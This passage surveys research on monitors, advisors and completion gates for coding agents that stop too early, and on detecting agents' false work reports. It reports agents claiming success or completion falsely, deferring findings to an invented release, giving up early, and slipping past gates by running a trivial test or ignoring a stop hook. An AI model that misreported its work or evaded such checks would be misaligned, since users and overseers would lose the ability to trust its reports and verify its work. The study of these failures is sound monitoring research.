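An agent that stops too early usually produces no error that a monitor could react to, unlike the blocked agents in *Knowing When to Stop*. In several controlled experiments, coding agents solved more tasks when a separate program or model watched the run or reviewed the work. In some cases, the monitor or reviewer found unfinished work as the agent was about to stop, and the agent then finished the task.

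However, none of these experiments reports how many premature stops the monitor caught, how many of those tasks the agent then finished, or how often the monitor delayed finished work. They mostly report the overall change in solved tasks, which also includes the effects of breaking the agent out of loops, correcting mistakes, and sometimes having a stronger model tell a weaker one how to fix the bug.

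### How LivePlan watches a run

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a progress monitor built on SWE-agent. LivePlan uses fixed rules to decide whether a run is in trouble, and it asks a language model, the advisor, what to do only if the rules find that it is. Liu and colleagues separate the two jobs because a model that has to give corrective advice tends to find a problem even when there isn't one.

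The rules use two summaries of the run:

- **A graph of actions**, called Graphectory. Each distinct action is a point, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. When the agent returns to an earlier action, the arrow points backwards, so a loop appears as a cycle. LivePlan also adds the agent's written reasoning, which lets it detect repeated thoughts.
- **A sequence of phases**, called Langutory. LivePlan labels actions as navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (triggering the bug), patching or validation.

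From these summaries, LivePlan detects ten signals.

| Signal | What the agent does | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premature patching | Edits code before locating the problem | Block |
| Skipped patching | Submits without a patch | Block |
| Skipped validation | Submits before checking the patch | Block |
| Action oscillation | Repeats a cycle of actions | Block |
| Thought oscillation | Repeats the same reasoning without progress | Block |
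| Prolonged navigation, reproduction, patching or validation (four signals) | Stays in one phase for a long time | Advise |
| Action revisit | Returns to an earlier action | Advise |

The threshold for a long stretch in one phase is seven consecutive steps. In plain SWE-agent runs, the longest stretch averaged 5.6 steps when the agent solved the task and 7.6 when it failed.

LivePlan checks every step before it takes effect:

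1. The agent proposes an action, and LivePlan provisionally adds it to both summaries.
2. If no rule applies, the harness runs the action.
3. If a rule applies, LivePlan selects a prewritten message for that signal. If at least five steps have passed since the advisor last wrote something, the advisor replaces the message with specific advice for the next step. It sees the issue, the recent steps, its previous advice and the prewritten message.
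4. For a blocking signal, the harness discards the action and gives the agent the advice. For other signals, it runs the action and adds the advice afterwards.

After five blocks in a row, the next action goes through even if it breaks a rule. An agent that keeps trying to submit can therefore still end the run.

Only two of the signals, skipped patching and skipped validation, directly concern stopping too early. They would catch an agent that submits no code or never tests its changes. The first rate-limiting run would pass both rules because the agent edited the code and ran tests before it stopped, and the rules don't check whether validation covered the whole request. The original version of Graphectory also counts even opening a test file after an edit as validation.

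### LivePlan's results

Liu and colleagues tested LivePlan with three agent models on SWE-bench Verified and on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex advised DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and MiniMax-M3 advised MiniMax-M2.5. The table shows the resolution rates on SWE-bench Pro.

| Version | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SWE-agent | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
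| SAGE | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| LivePlan's rules with prewritten messages only | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advisor every five steps, without the rules | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Full LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

SAGE is an earlier method in which the advisor reads a finished run and writes a new plan, and the agent then starts over.

On SWE-bench Verified, LivePlan raised the rate from 38.2% to 49.4% for DeepSeek, from 37.8% to 48.4% for Gemini and from 74.2% to 79.2% for MiniMax. It added at most 26 cents per task on either benchmark, and MiniMax's runs cost the same or less than without it.

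The best hint that LivePlan prevented premature stops comes from DeepSeek's runs. On SWE-bench Pro, LivePlan detected a plan violation (skipped patching, skipped validation or premature patching) in 80.7% of them. The average run grew from 16 to 30 steps, as one would expect if the agent had been stopping too soon. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to LivePlan discouraging shortcuts such as skipping validation.

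But for at least one model, correcting plan violations can't explain most of the improvement. MiniMax violated its plan in only 1.9% of its runs on SWE-bench Pro, so correcting those violations could account for at most 1.9 of the 5.5 points it gained. Across both benchmarks, LivePlan solved 244 tasks on which the plain agent had failed. Liu and colleagues count 72 of these runs as affected by plan violations and 128 by oscillation. They don't say how many of the 72 involved an attempt to submit.

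### Monitoring or advice from a stronger model?

The version with prewritten messages, which uses the rules without the advisor, gained 1.7 to 5.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 5.5 to 15.2 for full LivePlan. That is between a quarter and two fifths of the full improvement.

Even that may be too high. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks where two plain runs had the same outcome, to reduce the influence of chance. On these tasks, prewritten messages raised Gemini's score by 3.8 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.5, and did not raise MiniMax's. LivePlan raised DeepSeek's score by 7.2 points, Gemini's by 9.9 and MiniMax's by 3.4. These gains were 35% to 42% smaller than in the full comparison.

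This selection doesn't completely remove chance. An agent that solves a task one time in five will usually fail it twice in a row, so the task counts as a consistent failure even though a third plain run might solve it. Agents that fail most tasks would therefore appear to improve somewhat even if the monitor did nothing. The comparison between LivePlan and prewritten messages is more reliable because both use the same tasks.

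Most of LivePlan's benefit therefore depends on the advisor, which is a stronger model than the agent. Liu and colleagues consider a stronger advisor necessary, since a weaker one could offer little that the agent couldn't work out itself. In one run, the advisor named all five parts of the correct repair. When it gives advice like that, the advisor is doing some of the agent's work, and the experiment didn't test how well the advisor repairs the code alone. A developer who can afford the stronger model might do better to use it as the agent.

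Consulting the advisor every five steps without the rules achieved 37% to 85% of LivePlan's improvement. The rest may come from better timing, the ability to block an action or the prewritten hints that help the advisor focus. In one run with advice every five steps, the agent had just opened the file containing the bug when the advisor wrongly concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. Five steps later the advisor suggested a repair, but the agent had already decided to submit.

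### How agents respond when told they skipped a step

An earlier experiment separates the types of problem more clearly. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Graphectory to monitor SWE-agent, with prewritten messages instead of an advisor. They selected 86 cases from SWE-bench Verified, across DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Devstral Small, in which the plain agent repeatedly showed problematic behaviour.

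If the agent skipped a phase, the monitor discarded the step and told the agent which phase it had skipped and what to do next. If the agent was looping, the monitor discarded the step and told it to summarize what was failing and choose one decisive next action. If the agent spent too long in one phase, the monitor kept the step but warned the agent that it might be stuck.

The published percentages correspond to these counts:

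| | Plain agent | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs with oscillation | 86 | 5 |
| Runs with a plan violation | 43 | 11 |
| Solved tasks | 9 | 19 |

The agents almost always stopped looping after a warning, but the number of runs that skipped part of the plan fell only to about a quarter of what it had been. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent easily accepts a warning about a loop because it can see that its actions aren't working. To accept a warning about a skipped phase, it has to override its own belief about how far it has got. An agent that considers its fix sufficient may therefore submit it untested, even after being told to test. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure what the agents believed.

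LivePlan showed a similar pattern. Among the tasks it rescued, it eliminated oscillation in 104 of 128 affected runs, but plan violations in only 37 of 72. Sending a message is therefore a weak defence against an agent that wrongly treats its task as finished. Blocking the submission is stronger, but the agent can still get past the block by running a trivial test.

The rise from 9 to 19 solved tasks probably overstates the monitor's benefit. The agent without the monitor got credit for a task only if it succeeded in every repeated run, while the monitored agent seems to have had just one attempt. If an agent solves a task half the time and the monitor has no effect, the agent would get credit 25% of the time when it must succeed in two runs, but 50% of the time when it has a single monitored run.

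### Cadence and errors that rules miss

Rules based on the order of actions can't detect whether the agent has misunderstood the task. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran LivePlan in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repair tasks. The agent failed 152 of them, and LivePlan never intervened in 35 of those. In these 35 runs, the agent edited the wrong code, used faulty logic or repaired only part of the problem. A partial repair that looks finished is the same kind of failure as the first rate-limiting run.

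Their own monitor, Cadence, asks a language model to judge the run. The model reads the task, the recent steps and the action that the agent proposes to take next, then chooses one of two responses:

- **Advisory:** the run is on track or has only minor problems. The action goes ahead and the agent receives advice for later steps.
- **Replacement:** the agent is stuck or about to make things worse. The harness discards the action, and the agent has to propose another one with the monitor's advice.

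The first inspection is after five steps. Each advisory verdict lengthens the interval between inspections by two steps, up to 20, and a replacement resets it to five.

In one Django task, Cadence caught the agent stopping prematurely. The agent had to make sure that deleting a database object also cleared its identifier. Django deletes most objects through a standard code path but uses a faster one for objects without dependencies. The task concerned the faster path, but the agent changed the standard one and tried to submit. Cadence detected the mismatch, discarded the submission and directed the agent to the faster path. The agent made the change there and solved the task. In a run without Cadence, the agent submitted a wrong patch.

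Cadence's catch depended on timing. The monitor schedules inspections by counting steps, and an attempt to submit doesn't trigger one, so an agent can submit between inspections. In 23 of the 284 failures that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the agent finished before the first inspection. They suggest that the monitor could keep a checklist of the defects it has raised and refuse a submission until the agent has fixed them all. That would add a completion gate, but only for defects the monitor had already found.

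For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor. They used two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and Moatless. Moatless gives the agent 11 specialized tools instead of a general command line.

| Monitor | Solved in mini-SWE-agent | Solved in Moatless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.0% | 24.0% |
| LivePlan's rules with prewritten messages | 24.0% | 25.7% |
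| LivePlan | 26.7% | 35.3% |
| Advice every five steps | 34.0% | 30.7% |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 39.7% |

Cadence's lead over LivePlan in Moatless could be due to chance. LivePlan did better than regular advice in SWE-agent but worse in Moatless. Wang and colleagues think its rules work better with Moatless because specialized tools are easier to sort into phases than free-form commands. In both studies, the developers' own monitor ranked first, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

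Being able to discard a bad action seems to matter more than adjusting the inspection schedule. With inspections every five steps, mini-SWE-agent solved 34.0% of tasks with advice alone and 42.0% with both advice and replacement. The flexible schedule barely changed the solve rate (42.3%) but reduced inspections per task from 8.0 to 5.9.

The benefit again shrank as the agent became stronger relative to the monitor. With GPT-5.2 as the monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 25.3 points, Qwen3-Coder-480B gained 15.0 and GPT-5-mini gained 4.7. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-5-mini's smaller gain partly to its shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to intervene. But we would also expect a smaller gain if much of the benefit came from the monitor being better at solving the task.

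Two experts judged Cadence's intervention critical in 112 of the 246 solved tasks. They classified these cases by the mistake Cadence corrected, such as an incomplete repair, not by whether the agent was about to stop.

### When advice makes a successful run fail

A monitor's detailed advice can also make an agent fail a task it would have solved, if the agent follows the advice uncritically. In one example from Liu and colleagues' LivePlan study, the plain agent had solved a task in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. SAGE then gave it a new plan that involved editing a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and ended the run without a patch.

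LivePlan made MiniMax-M2.5 fail another Ansible task. At step 14, it detected prolonged navigation, and the advisor told the agent to start editing. The advisor correctly named all five parts of the repair in this run, but the agent made only some of the changes and later wrongly reversed one of them. It then submitted a partial patch, the kind of premature stop that a monitor should prevent. Without LivePlan, the agent had kept reading until step 24 and gathered enough context for a complete repair.

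The next table adds up such changes for the three models on SWE-bench Pro, counting only tasks in which each method intervened.

| Method | Solved before, failed with the method | Failed before, solved with the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAGE | 60 | 63 |
| Prewritten messages | 44 | 68 |
| Advice every five steps | 44 | 99 |
| LivePlan | 11 | 92 |

Regular advice rescued slightly more tasks than LivePlan, so LivePlan's overall lead comes from losing fewer successes.

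A plain agent may also fail a task that it solved before, so the monitor did not cause all of these losses. If the main comparison used one of the two plain runs, the published rates imply that DeepSeek failed about 13 of the tasks from that run's successes in the other. It failed 16 of them with prewritten messages and 16 with regular advice, so each method may have done little harm beyond ordinary variation. With LivePlan it failed only two, which suggests that LivePlan also rescued some runs that would have failed by chance.

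The Cadence study has the same problem. It tested GPT-5-mini with a simple monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. The model again solved at least 88% of the 145 tasks it had solved alone, so it lost up to 17 successes at the worst interval. The study didn't repeat the run without the monitor, so we can't tell how many of those losses the advice caused.

### Completion gates compared with a separate critic

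The experiments above monitor the whole run. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an agent tries to stop. It compares 17 ways of checking an agent's work, using seven models and about 30 tasks from each of Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Each model attempted each task three times.

The completion gates make the agent check its own work again. Some prompt it to inspect its changes or run tests, and others reject the completion and prompt it to continue. In another design, a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviews the work. It starts without the agent's conversation and receives the task, the changed files and, in some versions, the record of the run. It can run its own tests in the agent's environment but can't change the submission. The agent then uses the critic's findings to revise its work.

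The table shows the average change in the share of solved tasks, in percentage points. A cost of 1.5× is 50% more than the plain agent's.

| Design | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost on the two benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction in the system prompt to verify the work | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08× and 0.94× |
| Reminders during the run (3 versions) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× and 0.85–0.89× |
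| Gate that rejects completion (3 versions) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× and 1.48–1.56× |
| Gate that asks for a recheck, triggered early | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13× and 1.20× |
| Separate critic (4 versions) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× and 1.00–1.04× |

The critic did at least as well as the gates on average and cost less. After a gate rejection, the agent typically took 12 to 19 more steps, and it changed files in 86% to 96% of cases. The critic limits this extra work because it can report a specific fault.

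In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to translate a program from COBOL, an old business language, into Python. Its version passed its own tests, but the separate critic caught a premature stop by trying a calculation with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the original format left out. The agent reproduced the fault, corrected it and passed the hidden tests. Without the critic, the agent declared success with a version that failed them.

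Unlike LivePlan's advisor, the critic isn't stronger than most of the agents it reviews. It costs about a fifth as much per token as Qwen3.7-Max, yet Qwen3.7-Max gained 10.7 to 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench with the critic. A fresh check can evidently help even when the model doing it is no more capable than the agent. It may also help that the critic can run code, whereas the judges in Li's study could only read patches.

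The size of the effect is less certain. A single instruction in the system prompt raised scores by 3.3 and 3.9 points, so the critic's advantage over that instruction was 2.6 to 6.2 points on Terminal-Bench and at most 2.7 on SWE-bench Verified. Nearly all designs are also compared with the same plain runs. MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench Verified under all 17 designs, perhaps partly because its plain runs scored low by chance. With so few tasks, a difference of a point or two between designs is weak evidence that one is better.

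Zhang and colleagues don't report how many refusals were wrong, but the plain agents' success rates allow a rough estimate. Those agents succeeded in 55% of attempts on Terminal-Bench and 71% on SWE-bench Verified, so a gate that rejected every first attempt to finish would be wrong more than half the time.

Most of these probably only waste time, but some can break a correct solution. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a system that publishes files from several branches of a project. When an early gate prompted it to recheck its work, the agent published test files, left them in place and failed. The plain agent had restored the correct files and passed. A critic can also find a fault too late. In another run, the critic correctly reported that GLM-5.2's program didn't clean up after a cancelled task, but the 45-minute limit expired before the agent finished a repair.

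Repeating the review helped a little. On Terminal-Bench, one version of the critic scored 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four. Four critics working independently scored 65.8%, and the total cost was 1.33 times that of using one.

*StateAct* (2026) describes a stricter gate for agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs. Its reviewer sees only the original task and the machine, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. For the rate-limiting task, this reviewer would have to test the service itself instead of trusting the agent's test report.

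### A check for missing steps outside coding

A blog post, *Real-Time Failure Detection for Coding Agents*, reports that a very fast monitor can detect 71% of coding-agent failures with a false-alarm limit of 5%, but this figure comes from artificial data that a simulator generated without running a language model. In the original paper, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) states that no claim about real use is based on the figure. Dubey tested agents on research tasks and tasks with simulated tools, not on coding.

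The monitor learns what normal runs look like and raises an alarm when a run deviates from them. It takes about 200 microseconds per step, but it doesn't transfer well between models. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and applied it to another, it raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs and ranked runs no better than chance.

Simple checks for missing work did better. Seven of 30 runs ended without an answer. A five-line program that looked for an empty final message or an unanswered tool call caught all seven and raised no false alarms.

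In another experiment, agents had to call certain tools and report a total. One check recalculated the total from the tool results, and another tested whether the agent had made every required call. The first check caught 60% of the failed runs. Adding the second raised this to 96% by catching runs in which the agent had skipped a required call. Neither check flagged any of the 63 correct runs.

Dubey then returned 55 flagged runs to an earlier step and let the agent continue. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% of these runs on average, compared with 16% for retrying alone. The comparison with retrying alone, which the coding experiments above lack, shows that the message helped more than a second attempt by itself. Over all 120 runs, success rose from 52% to 73%, and no correct run failed as a result.

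These checks worked so well because Dubey knew in advance which calls each task required. For a coding task, someone would first have to turn the request into an equally precise list of requirements, which might include a limit that holds across several processes.

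## Observations from production use

In everyday use, nobody has hidden tests or a complete list of required steps, so field studies can rarely establish whether an agent finished its task. They instead measure what is easier to observe, such as whether a problem stops appearing in the record, whether the developer objects, or whether the agent's report matches what it did.

### How Meta's observer works

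Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a progress monitor that Meta added to a coding agent in an editor with thousands of users. To decide what Wink should detect, they read hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with "Dislike". They settled on three kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Specification drift:** the agent doesn't follow the instructions, or it makes changes that nobody requested.
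- **Reasoning problems:** the agent loops. It makes the same or a similar tool call three or more times in a row, keeps editing one file, or reasons at length without getting any closer to a solution.
- **Tool call failures:** the agent keeps calling tools incorrectly or ignores their errors.

A second model, the observer, looks for these problems without delaying the agent:

1. At fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment), the harness sends the observer the record of the session so far.
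2. The agent continues working while the observer reads.
3. After each of the agent's actions, the harness checks whether the observer has answered.
4. If the observer has found a problem, the harness inserts its guidance into the conversation. The developer doesn't see this message.

Suppose the observer receives the record of the port conflict at step 10 and answers after step 12. The agent reads the advice, which might be to find the process using the port, before step 13. By then the agent may have already solved the problem itself, as Nanda and colleagues saw in some cases.

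Unlike LivePlan, Wink can't block a submission, because it never makes the agent wait. If the agent ends its turn at step 11, Wink's advice arrives too late.

### How often Meta's agents misbehaved

To find out how common these problems were without Wink, Nanda and colleagues ran model-based classifiers on 42,920 sessions from five weeks of ordinary use. They also compared two Claude models.

| Misbehaviour | All sessions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
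| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Didn't follow instructions | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.20% |
| Loops | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Tool call failures | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% | – | – |

Opus followed instructions better than Sonnet, but it looped about two thirds more often. Both differences are too large to be due to chance. However, Nanda and colleagues don't report assigning the models at random, so developers may have given Opus harder tasks.

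The rates are approximate. The classifiers had to reach a precision of at least 80%, so up to a fifth of the sessions they flagged could be false alarms. Nanda and colleagues don't report how many real problems the classifiers missed.

The study has no category for premature stopping. The first rate-limiting run might count as not following instructions, because that category includes leaving out key details. But the study doesn't report how many sessions in that category ended with work missing.

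### The 15-day test

For 15 days, Meta ran Wink on half of its production traffic and left it off for the other half.

| Measure | Change with Wink | *p*-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tool calls that failed | −4.2% (from 5.29% to 5.07%) | 0.0096 |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% | 0.003 |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% | 0.014 |
| Execution time per session | −4.3% | 0.073 |

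These effects are small partly because they are averages over all sessions, including those where Wink found nothing to correct. If Wink intervened in about 29% of sessions, and those sessions would otherwise have used as many tokens as the others, it cut their token use by about 18%. The true figure is probably lower, because sessions with problems tend to be longer.

Because the split was random, the results are good evidence that Wink reduced costs and the need for human help. None of the four measures shows whether the code was complete, so we can't tell from them whether agents finished more tasks. An agent that stops too early also uses fewer tokens. Nanda and colleagues mention that advice about specification drift sometimes led an agent to end its turn and ask the developer for input.

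### What "recovered" means

Wink reports that agents recovered in about 91% of sessions with a single intervention. A model judge read each session through the 15th step after the intervention and counted a recovery if the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress again.

An agent can meet that standard without finishing its task. It might correct a failing test command, make progress for 15 steps, and then submit a rate limiter that works in only one process.

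The 91% is also high partly because Nanda and colleagues grouped sessions by number of interventions. When the first intervention works, a second is less likely to be needed, so successful sessions tend to fall in the single-intervention group. The last column combines both groups, using the published counts.

| Misbehaviour | Recovered, one intervention | Recovered, several interventions | Recovered, all |
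| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loops | 94.3% of 963 | 73.8% of 2,414 | 79.6% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% of 2,604 | 87.9% of 1,531 | 90.3% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% of 1,627 | 78.5% of 1,415 | 83.5% |
| **Total** | **90.9% of 5,194** | **79.1% of 5,360** | **84.9%** |

Loops have the highest recovery rate after one intervention but the lowest overall, because 71% of the sessions with loops needed more than one.

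Nanda and colleagues checked tens of sessions by hand and found that about 86% of the recoveries the judge had reported were real. At that rate, real recoveries would account for about 78 percentage points of the 91%, and false ones for the other 13, although the judge may also have missed some real recoveries.

The recovery rate has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many agents would have recovered without advice. A separate experiment gives some indication. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks across 711 sessions where it gave no advice, and in 15.1% across 759 sessions where it did. This reduction of less than a fifth is much smaller than a recovery rate of 85% or 91% might suggest, probably because many problems end without help or new ones take their place.

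Nanda and colleagues manually examined a sample of sessions in which the agent failed to recover after an intervention. In 37% the agent ignored the advice, and in 22% it ended the task prematurely. If that sample is representative, about 350 of the 10,554 sessions with an intervention ended prematurely. This estimate includes only early stops that followed a different problem, so it is a poor guide to how often agents stop too early overall.

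### Software with no limit on its loops

A loop can also continue because the program around the model has no rule to end it. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for this fault in 6,549 open-source Python projects that use language-model agents. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits. This is necessary because the eight agent frameworks it covers express the same behaviour in different ways.
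2. It draws these elements as a graph and looks for cycles, in which one step eventually leads back to itself.
3. It keeps the cycles that can repeatedly make costly calls or add to the stored conversation.
4. It checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. A limit of ten turns inside one agent, for example, doesn't help if an outer loop can restart that agent forever.

This produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74, and two of the researchers confirmed 68 of those. The confirmed faults were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those searched. The true number is probably higher, because comparisons with two other search methods revealed seven faults that IAL-Scan had missed, and two repeats of the whole analysis found only 64 and 60 of the 68.

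All 68 cases lacked an effective limit on the repeated path. In 17, the program retried after an error without a cap. In 16, the agent could make unlimited tool calls, and in 14, several agents could talk to each other with no limit on turns. The other 21 included workflows that return to an earlier stage and evaluators that keep sending work back.

LiteRAG, one of the affected projects, asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, it discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. In Bisheng, a loop continues as long as the model keeps requesting web searches, and each search makes the next prompt longer.

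NVIDIA's example code for a virtual assistant contains, in effect, a completion gate with no limit on retries. If the model returns an empty answer, the program adds an instruction to respond with real output and calls the model again. If the model kept returning empty answers, the program would run indefinitely. OpenDev avoids this by capping its reminders.

These are faults that could cause endless runs, not observed cases of them, and most of the named examples aren't coding agents. Still, coding harnesses usually end a run when the model replies without a tool call, and Hou and colleagues consider that kind of exit unsafe on its own. A harness with no cap on turns, such as Pi, depends on the model or the user to end the run. A cap would limit the cost of a loop, but it wouldn't detect the loop or help the agent finish.

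### False reports of success

The best field evidence on premature stops comes from agents' reports of their own work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had made public. A model extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. In about 3,600 of these (22.58%), the agent had misreported its work, typically by claiming success or completion too soon.

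The figure was 26.7% for command-line agents and 20.4% for agents in code editors. This may be because developers delegate larger tasks on the command line and follow each step less closely, but the two settings also involve different agents and tasks.

Inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the episodes over time, but they did not necessarily become more frequent, because the total number of episodes per user message fell. Part of the growth may reflect the increasing number of command-line sessions. The share still rose within each setting, but the increase was not statistically significant.

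Tang and colleagues could count only the false reports that developers noticed and objected to in the conversation. Their figures omit cases where a developer believed a false report or repaired the code without mentioning it.

To avoid this problem, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Peking University and Microsoft sampled reports at random, whether or not anyone had complained. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The sessions came from SWE-chat, one of the two collections that Tang and colleagues used, so the two studies' samples aren't fully independent.

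An agent that makes an unfaithful claim, such as miscounting the files it created, may still have finished the task. Yang and colleagues classified a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, and in 32% it had specifically overstated how complete the work was. These shares may not hold for claims that nobody challenged.

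In one case, a developer wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, saw the project build successfully and reported that all changes were in place. But separate controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still used plain text fields. In another case, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", although it had pushed the code to the wrong repository and the pull request hadn't changed. A gate that only built the project or ran those tests would have accepted the work in both cases.

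Correcting such a report took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded response and execution time. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude waits for the user's next message.

### A detector that compares the report with the record

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into separate claims and compare each with the record of the run. Its instructions describe the common kinds of false claim. As a baseline, they gave the same model access to the same record and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Both methods checked 2,356 claims from 409 reports.

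| | Unfaithful claims detected | Flagged claims that were unfaithful | Faithful claims flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% | 2.2% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% | 4.2% |

These error rates are much lower than those of Li's judges, but FaithDetector only checks whether the record supports what the agent said, while Li's judges had to decide whether a patch was correct. In the first rate-limiting run, FaithDetector could detect that the agent had never tested the limit across two processes. But if the agent had reported only that its two tests passed, the report would have been faithful even though the work was unfinished.

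The false-alarm rate is also per claim, and the reports averaged nearly six claims. If errors were independent, about 12% of entirely faithful reports of that length would trigger at least one alarm. Some alarms come from requiring too much evidence. In one report, the agent claimed that an installation command had created a file. The command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked afterwards.

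Yang and colleagues warn that the human annotations may contain the same errors as the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is. They also tested the detector only on finished sessions. Nobody has yet shown that an agent completes more work when it receives the detector's alarms before it stops.

### Accounts of agents that stop early

Developers have also described premature stops directly. The following accounts are anecdotes, so they show that the problem occurs in practice but can't establish how common it is.

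A coding agent may stop early because of the limit on how much text its model can take in. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reports that the model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it seemed to believe it was near that limit. It did this even with plenty of space left, and it consistently underestimated how much remained.

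To counter this, Cognition added reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also switched to a version of the model with a million-token context window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then behaved normally. The company published no figures for this effect, and the model is now a year old.

TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analyzed over 6,800 of her company's Claude Code sessions and concluded that the agent had become worse since about February 2026. One sign she cited was a rise in cases where a stop hook caught the agent giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking unnecessary questions.

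Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* gives counts from a GitHub issue with closely matching categories, probably the same data. A script recorded 173 violations in 17 days. Only 18 were premature stops, while in 73 the agent blamed existing problems and in 40 it asked for permission to continue. The script appears to look for typical phrases, so it could flag a justified handoff and miss an agent that simply says it is done. A rate also can't be calculated without the total number of attempts to stop.

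According to Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic later traced the wider complaints about Claude Code's quality to three faults in the harness, not to the models. One fault, introduced on 26 March, affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The harness was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once but did so on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. This fits *DeLoop*'s finding that models repeat calls when the record of them is missing. This fault can't explain a decline that began in February, but it shows that a harness change may cause new loop problems even when the model is the same.

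Harness faults can also end a run directly. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) classifies bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, including sessions expiring too early and interrupted sessions failing to resume from a saved point. The user gets unfinished work in these cases too, but the agent didn't decide to stop. Counting every short, unfinished run as a premature stop would therefore attribute some of the harness's faults to the model.

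Some agents postpone unfinished work instead of claiming that it is done. In O'Reilly's *My AI Kept Pushing Me to Ship So I Asked It Why*, a user describes a model that postponed 11 of 15 code-review findings to a later release. The model had already written that it had invented a future release as a place to defer work, and it resumed the practice within a day. OpenDev's to-do check would miss this if the agent removed the postponed items from its list.

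In *Tell HN*, a post from April 2026, a Claude Code user reports that the agent got past a completion gate. The gate is a stop hook that blocks the agent from finishing if it has changed source files without running tests afterwards, but it depends on the agent to run them. The user says the hook worked well until Claude 4.7, which routinely ignored its instructions. This is one person's experience, and the cause could be the model, the harness or the script.
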